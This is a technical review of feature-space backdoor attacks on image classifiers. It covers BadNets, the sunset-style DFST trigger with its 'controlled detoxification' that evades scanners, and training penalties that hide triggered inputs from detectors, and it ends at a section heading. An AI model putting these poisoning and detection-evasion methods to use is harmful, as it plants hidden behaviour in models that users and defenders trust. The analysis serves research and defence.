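# Feature-space backdoor attacks and how far they depend on white-box access to the target model

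## Backdoors, learned features and what an attacker can reach

A backdoor in a neural network is behaviour that an attacker has planted in the model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a change that the attacker knows how to make. The model performs as its owner expects on all other inputs. Most research on backdoors concerns image classification, where the attacker usually wants the model to assign every triggered image to one chosen class, called the target class. In a feature-space backdoor, the attacker defines, optimises or hides the trigger in the representations that a network learns, instead of fixing a pattern of pixels in advance. The name covers several designs, some of which require only a few altered training images, while others require control of the whole training run.

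### A pixel in the corner

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave one of the earliest and simplest demonstrations in *BadNets*, using MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They copied a random share of the training images, lit up a single pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, gave the copies a false label and trained a standard network on the mixture. That corner is dark in every untouched image, so the trigger never occurs by accident. Across all 90 combinations of a true digit and a false one, the network gave the false label on at least 99.91% of triggered test images, and its error on ordinary images was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of an honestly trained network. In a variant that shifted every digit to the next one up, the attack still worked when triggered copies made up only 10% of the training set.

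This happens through ordinary training, which adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total error over all samples. Among the samples with a bright corner pixel, that pixel predicts the false label perfectly, so using it reduces the error. Gu and colleagues picture the result as two networks side by side, one that reads the digit and one that detects the trigger, with a final layer that lets the second override the first. An attacker normally can't add a second network because the user fixes the architecture, but a single set of weights can do both jobs.

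The same method worked on photographs of American traffic signs. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, and the attacker labelled stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. Depending on the sticker, the backdoored networks misclassified between 90.3% and 94.2% of these stop signs. Their average accuracy on clean signs ranged from 87.1% to 90.2%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it stuck on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

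Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer of the digit classifier that responded specifically to the trigger. The traffic-sign networks had no such filters, but groups of neurons in their last convolutional layer became active only when the sticker was present. So even a backdoor with a plain pixel trigger works through learned features, and the term "feature-space" must mean something narrower to distinguish one attack from another.

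### Measuring a backdoor

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class, but papers differ on which inputs to count. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) excludes test samples that already belong to the target class, whereas the formula in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) averages over the whole test distribution. This choice changes the baseline. Suppose a model with no backdoor classifies ten equally common classes perfectly, and the trigger has no effect on it. Its attack success rate is 0% by the first method and 10% by the second.

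Clean accuracy is the backdoored model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. The attacker wants it to be close to the accuracy of a model without a backdoor, because users can check it. In the setting Gu and colleagues describe, the user keeps a validation set private and rejects any model that falls below a required accuracy on it. The set contains no triggers, so a backdoored model can pass this test.

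The poisoning rate is the share of training samples that the attacker has altered. If an attacker adds 10,000 poisoned images to 100,000 clean ones, the rate is 10% of the original set but 9.1% of the set on which the model trains. Guo and colleagues divide by the full training set, including the poisoned images, and also define a separate rate for each class. In a balanced ten-class dataset, poisoning half of one class gives a rate of 50% for that class but only 5% overall.

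That per-class figure matters most in clean-label attacks, where the attacker alters images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels alone. In a dirty-label attack such as BadNets, the attacker takes images from other classes and relabels them, for example by labelling a stop sign "speed limit". Clean-label poisoning is harder to spot because the labels are correct. It is also harder to make work, because a network can classify the poisoned image correctly from its ordinary content and is less likely to learn the trigger. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that the vast majority tested their methods only against dirty-label attacks.

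### What a feature extractor computes, and what a gradient adds

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer takes the numbers produced by the layer before it, forms weighted sums and passes these through a simple non-linear function σ, so that the activations of layer i are

aᵢ = σ(wᵢ aᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ),

where the weights wᵢ and biases bᵢ are what training adjusts. In the MNIST network of Gu and colleagues, an image enters as 28 × 28 brightness values. Two rounds of filtering and averaging and one further layer turn it into 512 activations, and a final layer converts these into ten probabilities, one for each digit. Everything before the final layer is the feature extractor. Writing it as g and the final layer as h, the whole model is f(x) = h(g(x)), and g(x) is the feature vector of the image x. The activations at any layer along the way are an internal representation of the input.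 Two photographs of the same kind of sign may differ in almost every pixel and still have feature vectors that lie close together, which is what makes the final layer's task easy.

Developers often reuse a feature extractor for a new task, and a backdoor in the extractor can carry over to the new model. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored classifier of American traffic signs, kept its convolutional layers and retrained the remaining layers on clean Swedish signs. The new model was 74.9% accurate on clean signs, slightly better than the 72.7% of a model built from a clean American classifier. With the trigger sticker present, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the other model. Because the retraining data was clean, this damage came from the inherited extractor. The effect is much weaker than the original attack, though, and no longer makes the model assign signs to a class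 the attacker chose.

To design a trigger rather than just pick one, an attacker needs to know how changes to the input affect the model's features and output. Gradients provide this information. Let L(f(x), t) be a loss that is small when the model assigns image x to the target class t. The gradient of L with respect to x gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value changes slightly. By repeatedly moving each pixel a little in the direction that lowers the loss, the attacker finds a change that pushes the image towards t. The attacker can also target the features directly. If z is the desired feature vector, the gradient of ‖g(x) − z‖² with respect to x shows how to alter the pixels to bring the image's features, g(x), closer to z. Computing either gradient exactly requires the weights of whichever model the attacker is using, because the calculation works backwards through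 the layers and multiplies by the weights of each. Training uses a different gradient, that of the loss with respect to the weights, and an attacker who controls training can choose that loss.

### Three meanings of "feature-space backdoor"

The most explicit definition of a feature-space attack comes from Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification*. They call their method DFST and use "trojan" to mean backdoor. They write the trigger as a function T that turns a natural input x into a triggered input T(x). The attacker seeks a model that gives x its true label and T(x) the target label, and they count the attack as stealthy if T(x) still looks like a natural member of the original class. Under their Definition 3, an attack is a feature-space attack if the difference Δ(T(x), x) is not a constant. Their trigger is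 a generative network that makes a photograph look as though it was taken at sunset, so the pixel changes depend on the photograph.

Cheng and colleagues contrast feature-space attacks with fixed patches and watermarks, but their definition includes some of these. A patch trigger replaces the pixels inside a mask m with a pattern v. Subtracting the original image x leaves m · (v − x), which depends on what the patch covers. On MNIST the covered corner is always dark, so the difference is the same for every image and the attack doesn't meet the definition. A sticker on a stop sign hides different pixels in every photograph (Gu and colleagues also scaled it to the size of the sign), so the difference varies and the attack meets the definition. Blending a faint picture into the whole image also meets it, because at blending strength λ the difference is λ(v − x). In their list of contributions,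 Cheng and colleagues describe existing pixel-space attacks as instances of feature-space attack. The literal definition supports this for most patches and blends, but it means that even BadNets on traffic signs counts as a feature-space attack.

WaNet, a warping method that Guo and colleagues describe in their overview, displaces the pixels of every image according to one fixed field of small shifts. The resulting change in pixel values differs from image to image, so WaNet satisfies Definition 3. The input-aware dynamic attack also satisfies it, because it generates a new pattern for each image. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless classifies both as input-space attacks. Although people struggle to see these triggers, the triggered images form a separate group in the network's internal representations, where a defender can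 find them.

The noise-based attack DEFEAT (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) does not meet the definition, because the difference between a triggered image and the original is constant. It sets T(x) = x + φ, where φ is a single noise pattern added to every image. The method's full name nevertheless includes the words "deep hidden feature", and Zhao and colleagues describe it as a "feature stealthy backdoor attack". These terms refer to the training, in which a penalty keeps the internal representations of clean and triggered images close together.

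Whether a change is "constant", and so whether an attack counts as feature-space under Definition 3, can depend on a clipping step that nobody would regard as essential to the attack. In *CatBack*, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) attack models that work on tabular data, also by adding one universal perturbation to every input. They then clip each value to the range found in the dataset and point out that the change therefore differs from one sample to the next. The same would happen to additive noise on an image wherever a pixel was already close to pure black or pure white.

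It is more useful to keep three properties apart.

- The trigger's pixel change varies with the input, as in Definition 3. This describes the image and implies nothing about access to a model: a warping field can come from a random number generator.
- The attacker optimises the trigger or the poisoned data against internal representations. Abbasi and colleagues describe "feature-collision" attacks of this type, in which a poisoned image keeps a plausible label while the attacker manipulates its representation. An older attack that Cheng and colleagues discuss selects a few neurons in an existing model and makes them sensitive to the trigger. Methods like these need some feature extractor to optimise against, though it need not be the victim's.
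- The finished backdoor is inconspicuous in the internal representations. This is what Xu and colleagues mean by feature-space stealthiness, and it developed as a response to defences. *Backdoor Attack with Imperceptible Input and Latent Modification* starts from the observation that many countermeasures exploit traces which backdoors leave in the latent space, another name for internal representations, and extends invisibility from the image to those representations.

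An attack can have any combination of these properties. WaNet's trigger varies with the input but its representation is conspicuous, whereas DEFEAT has a fixed trigger and a concealed representation. Zhao and colleagues also optimise DEFEAT's noise pattern, but against the model's final output rather than a feature vector. *Imperceptible Backdoor Attack* aims for both variation and concealment. A network sets the parameters of the trigger noise separately for each image, and the design extends, as in the subtitle, "from input space to feature representation".

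Attackers who hide a backdoor in the model's representations often control training, since the direct way to hide it is to add a penalty to the training loss. But Xu and colleagues also list methods that require control of only some of the training data. An attacker can include some triggered samples with their correct labels, use a weaker trigger in the training data than at test time, or vary the trigger between samples. Each of these blurs the boundary between clean and triggered inputs. Xu and colleagues add that newer defences thoroughly remove at least one of these attacks, so backdoors hidden without control of training may be easier to remove.

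Research on malware and tabular data uses "feature space" differently. A malware detector typically receives a list of a program's measured properties, such as the permissions it requests, and the feature space is the space of those lists. *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities* (Tian, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) contrasts it with the "problem space" of working programs, where an attacker can change only properties that a real application could plausibly have. For Tajalli and colleagues, the features are the columns of a table. An engineer chooses such features before training, and they correspond to the pixels of an image, not to the activations of a hidden layer. A paper on "feature-space" triggers for malware may therefore describe what an image researcher would call an input-space attack.

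### Levels of access

How much an attacker can see is separate from how much they can change, but most published attacks fit one of the following combinations.

| Access | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| Poison-only | Place altered samples in the training data, with no other contact with the victim |
| Poisoning and queries | Also submit inputs to a model and observe labels, scores or feature vectors |
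| Readable weights (white-box access) | Compute any activation or gradient of the model exactly |
| Training control | Choose the loss, the schedule or the weight updates |
| Supply of the finished model | Train the model privately, edit its weights and hand it to the user |

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, showed early on that an attacker can plant a backdoor through data poisoning alone. Their attacker knows neither the victim's model nor its training data and can only add a few samples to the dataset, as a dishonest member of a data-collection team might. Against face recognition models with about 600,000 training images, around 50 poisoned images (less than 0.01%) produced an attack success rate above 90% for a trigger such as a pair of glasses. Five were enough to make the system mistake images resembling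 one particular picture for a chosen person. These were dirty-label attacks with hand-picked triggers, so they needed no gradients.

How much an attacker learns from a query depends on what the service returns. A label shows only the predicted class. Scores also show how close the other classes were, so an attacker can estimate the gradient roughly by changing the input slightly and measuring the effect. Doing this one value at a time for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels would take more than 150,000 queries per step, so practical methods have to use fewer. If the service returns feature vectors, the attacker sees g(x) itself and can measure directly how close two inputs are in the representation, but still doesn't know which pixels to change to bring them closer.

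In a poisoning attack, the attacker must also prepare the data before the victim trains a model on it. Any model that the attacker queries or whose weights they read at that stage must therefore be a different one, perhaps an earlier version of the victim's system or a public feature extractor that the victim plans to build on. The attacker can query the poisoned model only after training, to confirm that the backdoor works or to help adjust the trigger.

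The positions also don't form a strict ranking. Guo and colleagues allow an attacker with only partial control to know the architecture, the loss function and the training settings, none of which reveals the weights. Someone who hides malicious code in a victim's training software may control the loss without seeing the trained model. A supplier has the most freedom over the weights but may know little about what happens to them afterwards. Gu and colleagues used that freedom in their traffic-sign experiments. Before the retraining on Swedish signs, they multiplied by 20 the input weights of the neurons that responded to the sticker. This further lowered accuracy on triggered signs, from 61.6% to 45.1%, but it also lowered accuracy on clean signs from 74.9% to 68.3%, which a careful user might notice.

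The usual labels blur these distinctions. For Abad and colleagues, a white-box attacker has full access to the architecture, weights, training process and training data, such as someone who plants a backdoor in their own model and then publishes it. For Tajalli and colleagues, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the victim model but "may or may not control the training process". Guo and colleagues use "white-box" for defenders who can inspect a model's weights, and call an attacker's control over training "full control". A claim that an attack "assumes a white-box setting" could therefore mean that the attacker reads a model, trains it or creates it. Here, white-box access means only that the attacker can read the target's architecture and weights and so compute its gradients.

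The term "black-box" is also imprecise. Chen and colleagues use it for an attacker who does not know the model's architecture, and their attack involves no queries. Tajalli and colleagues' black-box attacker does not know the architecture either, but has the victim's entire training dataset, a considerable advantage that Chen and colleagues expressly rule out.

An attacker who cannot read the victim's weights can train or download a substitute model and compute gradients on it. In a method by Zhong and colleagues that Guo and colleagues review, the attacker uses a substitute to find a faint noise pattern that moves images of one class into the target class, then poisons the victim's training data with that pattern. On a German traffic-sign dataset, poisoning rates between 1.7% and 4.7% gave an attack success rate of about 90% in models trained from scratch. Tian and colleagues consider a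 malware attacker who knows neither the training set nor the detector and builds a substitute from separately collected programs, though this attacker must still know which properties the detector measures. In both cases the attacker has full access to the substitute's weights and gradients but no access to the victim's. Whether a substitute can replace white-box access depends on how well a trigger or poison computed on it works on the victim's model.

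For DFST, by contrast, Cheng and colleagues assume an attacker who has the model and the training data and controls the training process. For DEFEAT, Zhao and colleagues assume full access to both the training and the victim model. In both cases the attacker then releases the finished model to the public. Until then, the "victim model" is the attacker's own, so the attacker can compute its gradients, just as with a substitute model. The attacker doesn't need to break into anyone's system to read the weights, but does need somebody to adopt the model.

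## Triggers made by a style-changing generator

DFST makes its trigger with a separate image-generating network, which the attacker can train without access to the classifier. The next step requires extensive access, because the attacker repeatedly inspects and retrains the classifier so that it stops relying on the parts of the trigger that a defender could easily reconstruct.

### A sunset as the trigger

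The trigger generator is one of the two generators in a CycleGAN, which translates images from one style to another without needing matched pairs for training. Such pairs, like the same frog photographed at noon and at sunset, are rare, so a CycleGAN learns from two unrelated collections. Cheng and colleagues used 250 sunset pictures from a public weather dataset and a random 10% of the images in each class of the classifier's training set. They trained four networks together. The trigger generator, T, turns ordinary images into sunset ones, and a second generator, R, does the reverse. Each style also has a discriminator, which is trained to distinguish real images from generated ones.

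T and the sunset discriminator D compete over the quantity

E[log D(b)] + E[log(1 − D(T(a)))],

where a is an ordinary image, b is a genuine sunset picture, E is the average over images, and D outputs the probability that a picture is genuine. Training adjusts D to raise this quantity and T to lower it, which T can do only by producing pictures that D mistakes for sunsets. On its own, this objective would allow T to return the same convincing sunset for every input. A cycle-consistency loss discourages that:

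‖R(T(a)) − a‖₁ + ‖T(R(b)) − b‖₁.

One loss term penalizes pixel differences between a picture and the version translated into the other style and back, so T(a) has to keep enough of the frog for R to restore it. This term has ten times the weight of another, the "identity" loss, which is meant to stop a generator from altering an image that already has its output style.

After training, the attacker needs only the generator T, whose weights they keep secret. To activate the backdoor, they run an image through T and submit the result to the classifier. A defender who guesses that the trigger resembles a sunset still doesn't have T. Cheng and colleagues suggest that an effective defence may have to reconstruct the generator from the backdoored classifier.

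Defenders can also use a CycleGAN to reconstruct an unknown trigger, as *NNoculation* (2020) does from 500 clean images and 200 suspicious ones. Attackers can use styles other than a sunset. *MakeupAttack* (2024) uses makeup on faces, and *Gungnir* (2025) uses image style to trigger backdoors in diffusion models, which generate pictures instead of classifying them.

### The purple shortcut

The next stage is dirty-label poisoning, as in BadNets. For CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, Cheng and colleagues passed 100 images from each class through T and gave the results the target label. They then trained an existing classifier on these and the ordinary images. The styled images amounted to 2% of the original training set. The proportion was 5% for a ten-class subset of ImageNet, which has larger photographs, and 10% for a 20-person subset of the face dataset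 VGG-Face. This stage ends when attack success and clean accuracy are both high.

By then the backdoor works, but the classifier may not have learned to recognise a sunset. T changes many features at once, and the classifier can learn any of them that separates the styled images from the rest. In one example, the styled images had a purplish cast and the classifier learned to detect that, so a plain colour filter that turned images purple activated the backdoor without any of the subtler changes.

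This shortcut makes the backdoor much easier to find, though it doesn't weaken the attack, because every image that T produces contains the purple cast. Instead of recovering the many unknown weights of T, a deep network, a defender can look for a filter that mixes the red, green and blue values of each pixel, which has only twelve coefficients, including three constants. ABS, a 2019 scanner that searches a trained model for signs of a backdoor, exposed the model by recovering a simple filter equivalent to the purple one.

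Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image*, found the same tendency with a different method. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 using 11 attacks at a poisoning rate of 5%. For each image, they searched for a small set of pixels that preserved the network's output when random noise replaced the others. On clean images, these pixels covered much of the main object. On triggered images, they were few and scattered, even for the eight attacks, including DFST, whose triggers cover the whole image.

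As a check, Huang and colleagues poisoned new training sets with only part of each full-image trigger, covering about 40% of the picture, and tested the resulting models with the complete trigger. Attack success hardly fell. Their attacker has no control over training, so the result applies to poisoning with styled images but not to a network retrained as described below. It also concerns which areas of the image the network uses, not which colours, so it is better evidence of the general problem than of the purple example.

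In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) studied four other attacks, including BadNets and WaNet. They found that patterns quite unlike the original trigger could activate the same backdoor, with success rates above 90% even after defences had disabled the original. They computed these patterns by gradient-based optimisation, which can also fool networks that have no backdoor. To check that a pattern was using the backdoor, they measured whether it moved the image's features in the same direction as the original trigger.

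### Controlled detoxification

Cheng and colleagues call their remedy controlled detoxification. The name reflects the attacker's point of view, because the procedure removes the easily detected features but leaves the backdoor in place. It first searches for "compromised" neurons, which respond much more strongly when the trigger is present.

For each neuron in each hidden layer, the attacker compares the activation a on ordinary images with the activation a′ on the styled versions of the same images. With δ = a′ − a, a neuron counts as compromised if

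δ > λ · m and δ > γ · a,

where m is the largest activation in that layer on ordinary images, and λ and γ are thresholds that the attacker chooses. In a convolutional layer, the whole output of one filter counts as a single neuron, and a is the sum of its values. The condition with λ excludes neurons whose response grows many times over but stays too faint to matter. The condition with γ excludes neurons that were already strongly active and became only somewhat more so.

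In a hypothetical example with m = 10, λ = 0.3 and γ = 2, the increase must exceed both 3 and twice the neuron's ordinary activation.

| Neuron | Ordinary image | Styled image | Increase δ | δ > 3? | δ > 2a? | Compromised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Q | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.49 | No | Yes | No |
| R | 8.0 | 12.0 | 4.0 | Yes | No | No |

This rule counts only increases. If the trigger silences a neuron, δ is negative and the search skips that neuron, although the change could reveal just as much about the trigger.

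The attacker next works out which visible feature a compromised neuron detects. For this they train a feature injector J, a small network that takes an image x and returns an altered image J(x). Its training minimises

−w₁A + w₂C − w₃S + w₄L(f(J(x)), t),

where f is the classifier, t is the target class and the weights w₁ to w₄ set the balance between four terms:

- A is the activation of the compromised neuron on J(x). The minus sign means that training pushes it up.
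- C is the change in the activations of the other neurons in the same layer. Keeping it small isolates the feature that belongs to the compromised neuron.
- S is a structural similarity score between x and J(x), which approximates how alike two images look to a person. A style change alters nearly every pixel, so a pixel-by-pixel distance would be large even for images that look much the same.
- L is the loss for the target class, so this term favours features that actually activate the backdoor.

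This step changes only J and keeps the classifier's weights fixed. But three of the four terms depend on the classifier's activations or output, so the gradient has to pass back through the classifier to reach J.

Once trained, J can add the purple cast (or whatever else the neuron detects) to ordinary images. The attacker adds these images to the training data with their correct labels, keeps the target label on the sunset images, and trains the classifier again. The purple cast now appears in both groups, so it no longer predicts the target class by itself. To tell the groups apart, the classifier has to use something that T adds and J does not.

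The model may then learn another simple feature, so the attacker repeats the process. In the published example, the features injected in the first two rounds were mostly colour filters, and those in the third were more complex and subtle. The process ends when J can no longer reach a low loss or the attacker runs out of computing budget.

J's design therefore determines which features count as simple. Cheng and colleagues made J slightly simpler than T. If J were too limited, it would miss shortcuts that a better scanner could find. If it could reproduce the full sunset style, the attacker would be retraining the model on correctly labeled images that contain the real trigger, which would start to erase the backdoor.

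Measurements inside a VGG network trained on GTSRB, the German traffic-sign dataset, suggest that the method works as intended. The number of compromised neurons fell from round to round, especially in the early layers, and the number from which J could recover a working feature fell even faster. However, the researchers trained J on only one neuron at a time. Their explanation is that the remaining neurons represent the trigger jointly. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a search over groups of neurons would succeed.

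### Which steps need access to the classifier

The table lists only gradients that the attacker uses to design images. It omits the gradients used in ordinary training because whoever runs the training software gets them automatically.

| Step | Reads activations inside the classifier | Uses gradients through the classifier to design images | Needs training control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the sunset generator | No | No | No |
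| Train the classifier on styled, relabelled images | No | No | No, although DFST's attacker has it |
| Find compromised neurons | Yes | No | No |
| Train the feature injector | Yes | Yes | No |
| Add the injector's images and retrain | No | No | Yes |
| Activate the finished backdoor | No | No | No |

Training the generator requires a sample of images like those the classifier handles. Cheng and colleagues took these from the classifier's own training set, but the CycleGAN's loss does not depend on the classifier. An attacker who could only contribute data could still supply the styled images, but could not choose when the classifier's training stops.

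White-box access first becomes necessary at the detoxification step. An attacker can find the compromised neurons by reading activations, but training the injector J as published requires exact gradients. Control over training matters because the correction comes after the attacker has seen what the classifier learned. The injector's images are ordinary files with correct labels, so in principle someone could place them in a dataset in advance. They would then have to be generated using a different network, and would help only if the victim's network learned similar shortcuts.

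### Attack success and clean accuracy

Cheng and colleagues tested DFST on nine classifiers with NiN, VGG and ResNet architectures. The table gives clean accuracy before and after poisoning, the attack success rate after poisoning, and the number of neurons from which ABS could reconstruct a trigger at that stage.

| Dataset and classifier | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success | Neurons exposed by ABS |
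|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, NiN | 91.4% | 91.6% | 97.8% | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 92.5% | 93.0% | 98.0% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet32 | 91.8% | 92.2% | 98.5% | 2 |
| GTSRB, NiN | 96.3% | 96.7% | 99.7% | 3 |
| GTSRB, VGG | 97.3% | 96.6% | 98.9% | 5 |
| GTSRB, ResNet32 | 96.7% | 96.9% | 99.9% | None |
| VGG-Face, VGG | 83.1% | 80.7% | 85.2% | None |
| VGG-Face, ResNet50 | 81.9% | 79.4% | 92.0% | None |
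| ImageNet subset, ResNet101 | 91.2% | 90.4% | 99.0% | None |

All these figures are for the classifiers before detoxification, a step meant to defeat scanners. The high success rates therefore come from the sunset generator and relabelled data, without any step that inspects the network.

Clean accuracy rose slightly for five classifiers and fell for four. The largest losses, 2.4 and 2.5 percentage points, were on the two face recognition models, which also had the lowest attack success despite the highest proportion of poisoned images. Cheng and colleagues report using 200 test images for each classifier. With 200 images, each one accounts for half a percentage point, so changes of less than one point would mean little. But a single pass over 200 images cannot produce a figure such as 99.9%, so some of the results may be averages or come from larger sets.

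Attack success rates stayed high after detoxification, at 97.0% to 99.9% across the six CIFAR-10 and GTSRB classifiers, according to the appendix. The detoxified classifiers' clean accuracy ranged from 1.8 points below that of the original classifiers to 0.3 points above. Losses of 1.8 and 1.5 points both occurred on CIFAR-10, so hiding the backdoor may reduce accuracy slightly more than planting it does.

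The attack ran on a single consumer graphics card, an RTX 2080 Ti. Training the generator took the longest, about 5 hours, and this step needs no access to the classifier. Poisoning took 15 to 90 minutes, and detoxification took 1 to 2.5 hours.

The evidence that the trigger is visually stealthy is weaker. Besides showing sample pictures, Cheng and colleagues tested styled images on the nine classifiers before poisoning, to see whether the original class was still recognisable. The classifiers labelled between 55% and 88% of the images correctly. Eight of the nine did better on these than on images altered with an Instagram filter or a simulated reflection, but the CIFAR-10 models scored only 55% to 61%, compared with more than 91% on unaltered images. The researchers attribute the drop to the absence of sunsets in the original training data, which is plausible, but a classifier's errors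 are an uncertain guide to what a person would notice.

### Retraining and altered images

Adversarial training, which hardens a model against small pixel changes, might weaken a backdoor even if the user doesn't know it is there. Cheng and colleagues tried two standard forms, FGSM and PGD, on the six detoxified classifiers, starting from clean images only. Attack success remained between 94.3% and 99.8%. The success rate fell to as little as 41.6% for a backdoor triggered by a simple colour filter, but stayed above 99% for one triggered by a plain watermark, so this durability isn't unique to DFST. Since the purple shortcut is itself a colour filter, a DFST backdoor without detoxification might be just as fragile, but the comparison didn't include such a model.

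They also altered images before passing them to two traffic-sign classifiers. Attack success fell on one of them, ResNet32, contradicting their conclusion that no alteration degraded it. It fell from 99% to 88% when they shrank each image by four pixels and padded it back to size. The milder of two noise settings reduced it to 86% and lowered clean accuracy from 92% to 88%. The stronger noise reduced attack success to 71%, but also cut clean accuracy to 65%, which few users would accept. The other classifier, VGG, was less affected, with attack success of at least 93% throughout.

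### What the scanners found

Three scanners published in 2019 and 2020 failed to detect the DFST models, and at least one of these failures has an explanation that does not depend on detoxification. Neural Cleanse (2019) searches, for each class, for the smallest patch or pattern that makes the classifier choose that class for any image. It flags a model if one class needs an unusually small pattern, which gives an anomaly index above 2. The nine DFST models scored between 1.31 and 1.92. Cheng and colleagues attribute these scores to the sunset trigger changing the whole image, so that an equivalent pixel pattern would be very large. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) likewise uses DFST as an example of an attack that breaks the assumption that triggers are small.

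The only direct comparison of the models before and after detoxification uses the detector ABS. It raises the activation of individual neurons to find those that can change the classifier's output, then tries to reconstruct a trigger from them. ABS detected five of the nine models before detoxification and none afterwards. It missed the other four, including all three that work with larger images, even before detoxification, so the test shows no benefit from the white-box steps for those models.

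The result for the other five is also less general than it looks. Detoxification picks out suspicious neurons and trains J to reconstruct a trigger from them, much as ABS does. In effect, the attacker runs a similar scanner during training and corrects whatever it finds. The attack's success against ABS is therefore expected, and it gives less reason to expect success against a scanner that searches in another way.

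The third scanner, Universal Litmus Patterns (2020), learns a set of test images to which clean and backdoored models respond differently. Cheng and colleagues trained it on 500 clean and 500 backdoored models, then applied it to the three DFST models with larger images. It missed all three. None of its training models had a DFST backdoor, and the researchers considered it infeasible to produce enough models that did. Poisoning and detoxification take 1.25 to 4 hours per model, so 500 models would occupy one GPU for roughly 26 to 83 days.

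Later scanners do better when they have examples of the attack. In *BEAGLE*, which shares several authors with DFST, Cheng, Tao and colleagues (2023) ran ABS on 30 clean and 30 DFST-attacked CIFAR-10 models. ABS missed 24 of the attacked models. After they adapted its search using triggered images from five other DFST models, it missed five.

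## Training the network to give triggered inputs a chosen internal representation

The DFST attacker finds and corrects suspicious neurons after each round of training. An attacker who controls training can also shape the internal representation directly, by adding a term to the training loss. Most attacks of this kind follow a common pattern. Take an ordinary image x with true label y, its triggered version T(x) and the target class t. The attacker trains the classifier f to minimise

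L(f(x), y) + L(f(T(x)), t) + λ · D(g(T(x)), r).

The two classification losses, written L, are those of any dirty-label backdoor. The last term penalizes the distance D between the triggered image's features, g(T(x)), and a reference r that the attacker has chosen, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The function g can stand for the layers up to any point in the network, so the attacker also chooses the layer at which the penalty applies.

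With the penalty weight λ set to 0, the features of triggered images can end up anywhere, provided that the later layers still assign them to the target class t. A positive λ pulls those features toward the chosen representation r. If r describes clean images, triggered images become harder to pick out, and if it describes the target class, the backdoor can survive replacement of the later layers. Either way, the penalty changes the weights during training, so an attacker who can only query the model cannot impose it.

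### Hiding among clean images

Many detectors examine the features of all the images a model places in one class. If that class is "cat", clean cat photographs produce cat features, while a triggered photograph of a dog produces dog features plus those of the trigger, so the images tend to form two groups. In *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, Tan and Shokri (2019) trained a classifier to remove this difference, a method they call adversarial embedding.

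Their distance comes from a discriminator, a small three-layer network that receives a feature vector and estimates whether it came from a triggered image. The classifier minimises

L(f(x), y) − λ · M(g(x), b),

where M is the discriminator's error, b is 1 for a triggered image and 0 for a clean one, and y is the label in the poisoned training set. As in DFST's generator training, the two networks have opposite aims, but here they concern features instead of the appearance of images: the discriminator trains to lower M and the classifier to raise it. If even a well-trained discriminator can't tell the two sets apart, they overlap.

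Tan and Shokri added the trigger, a white square of 4 × 4 pixels, to the corner of 5% of the training images and relabelled those images as the target class. They first trained an ordinary backdoored network, then continued training it with the discriminator for 30 passes through the data in most tests.

To check whether the features of clean and triggered images overlapped, Tan and Shokri divided the feature vectors into two clusters and scored how well the clusters separated the two kinds of image. A score of 1 means that the separation is exact, and a score near 0 means that it is no better than random. They tested DenseNet and VGG on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. The ordinary backdoor scored at least 0.979 in all four combinations. With adversarial embedding, the score fell to 0.0006 for VGG on CIFAR-10, but only to 0.642 for VGG on GTSRB. When Tan and Shokri removed the more heavily poisoned cluster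 and trained a new network on the remaining images, the attack success rate was still between 74.3% and 96.2%, compared with at most 1.9% for the ordinary backdoor.

These results depend on whose network computes the features. The clustering used features from the attacker's network, which was trained to conceal the backdoor. If the data's owner trained a separate network on the same images with an ordinary loss, the case would be the same as the ordinary backdoor, where the clusters separated almost perfectly. Adversarial embedding therefore protects an attacker who supplies the model or controls the training software, but not one who only supplies data.

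There is also a limit to how closely the two sets of features can match. *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines a distance between two distributions that makes this easy to see. It is the largest difference between the two distributions' average values under any function that assigns each item a value between 0 and 1. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for completely separate ones. A discriminator, which is a network trained to tell the distributions apart, can estimate it.

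Tang and colleagues apply this distance to images and labels together, but it also works for feature vectors. Suppose a model with ten equally common classes labels clean images correctly and assigns 97% of triggered images to the target class. A function that is 1 when the later layers assign a feature vector to the target class and 0 otherwise averages 0.97 over triggered images and 0.10 over clean ones, so the distance is at least 0.87. This holds at every layer, because the later layers compute the class from that layer's output alone. No penalty can reduce the distance below 0.87 without lowering attack success. But triggered images can still become indistinguishable from clean images of the target class, which is enough to evade a detector that examines one predicted class at a time.

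Tan and Shokri also tried a penalty aimed at a known defence that removes the neurons whose average activation differs most between clean and triggered images. They used the network's own earlier activations as the reference, with those of the backdoor neurons multiplied by 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶. Later layers can amplify the faint signal, so the backdoor still works, but the difference in activation is too small for the defence to detect. The general version with a discriminator took 1,000 passes to resist the same defence and resisted it less well.

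### Measuring the distance by moving points

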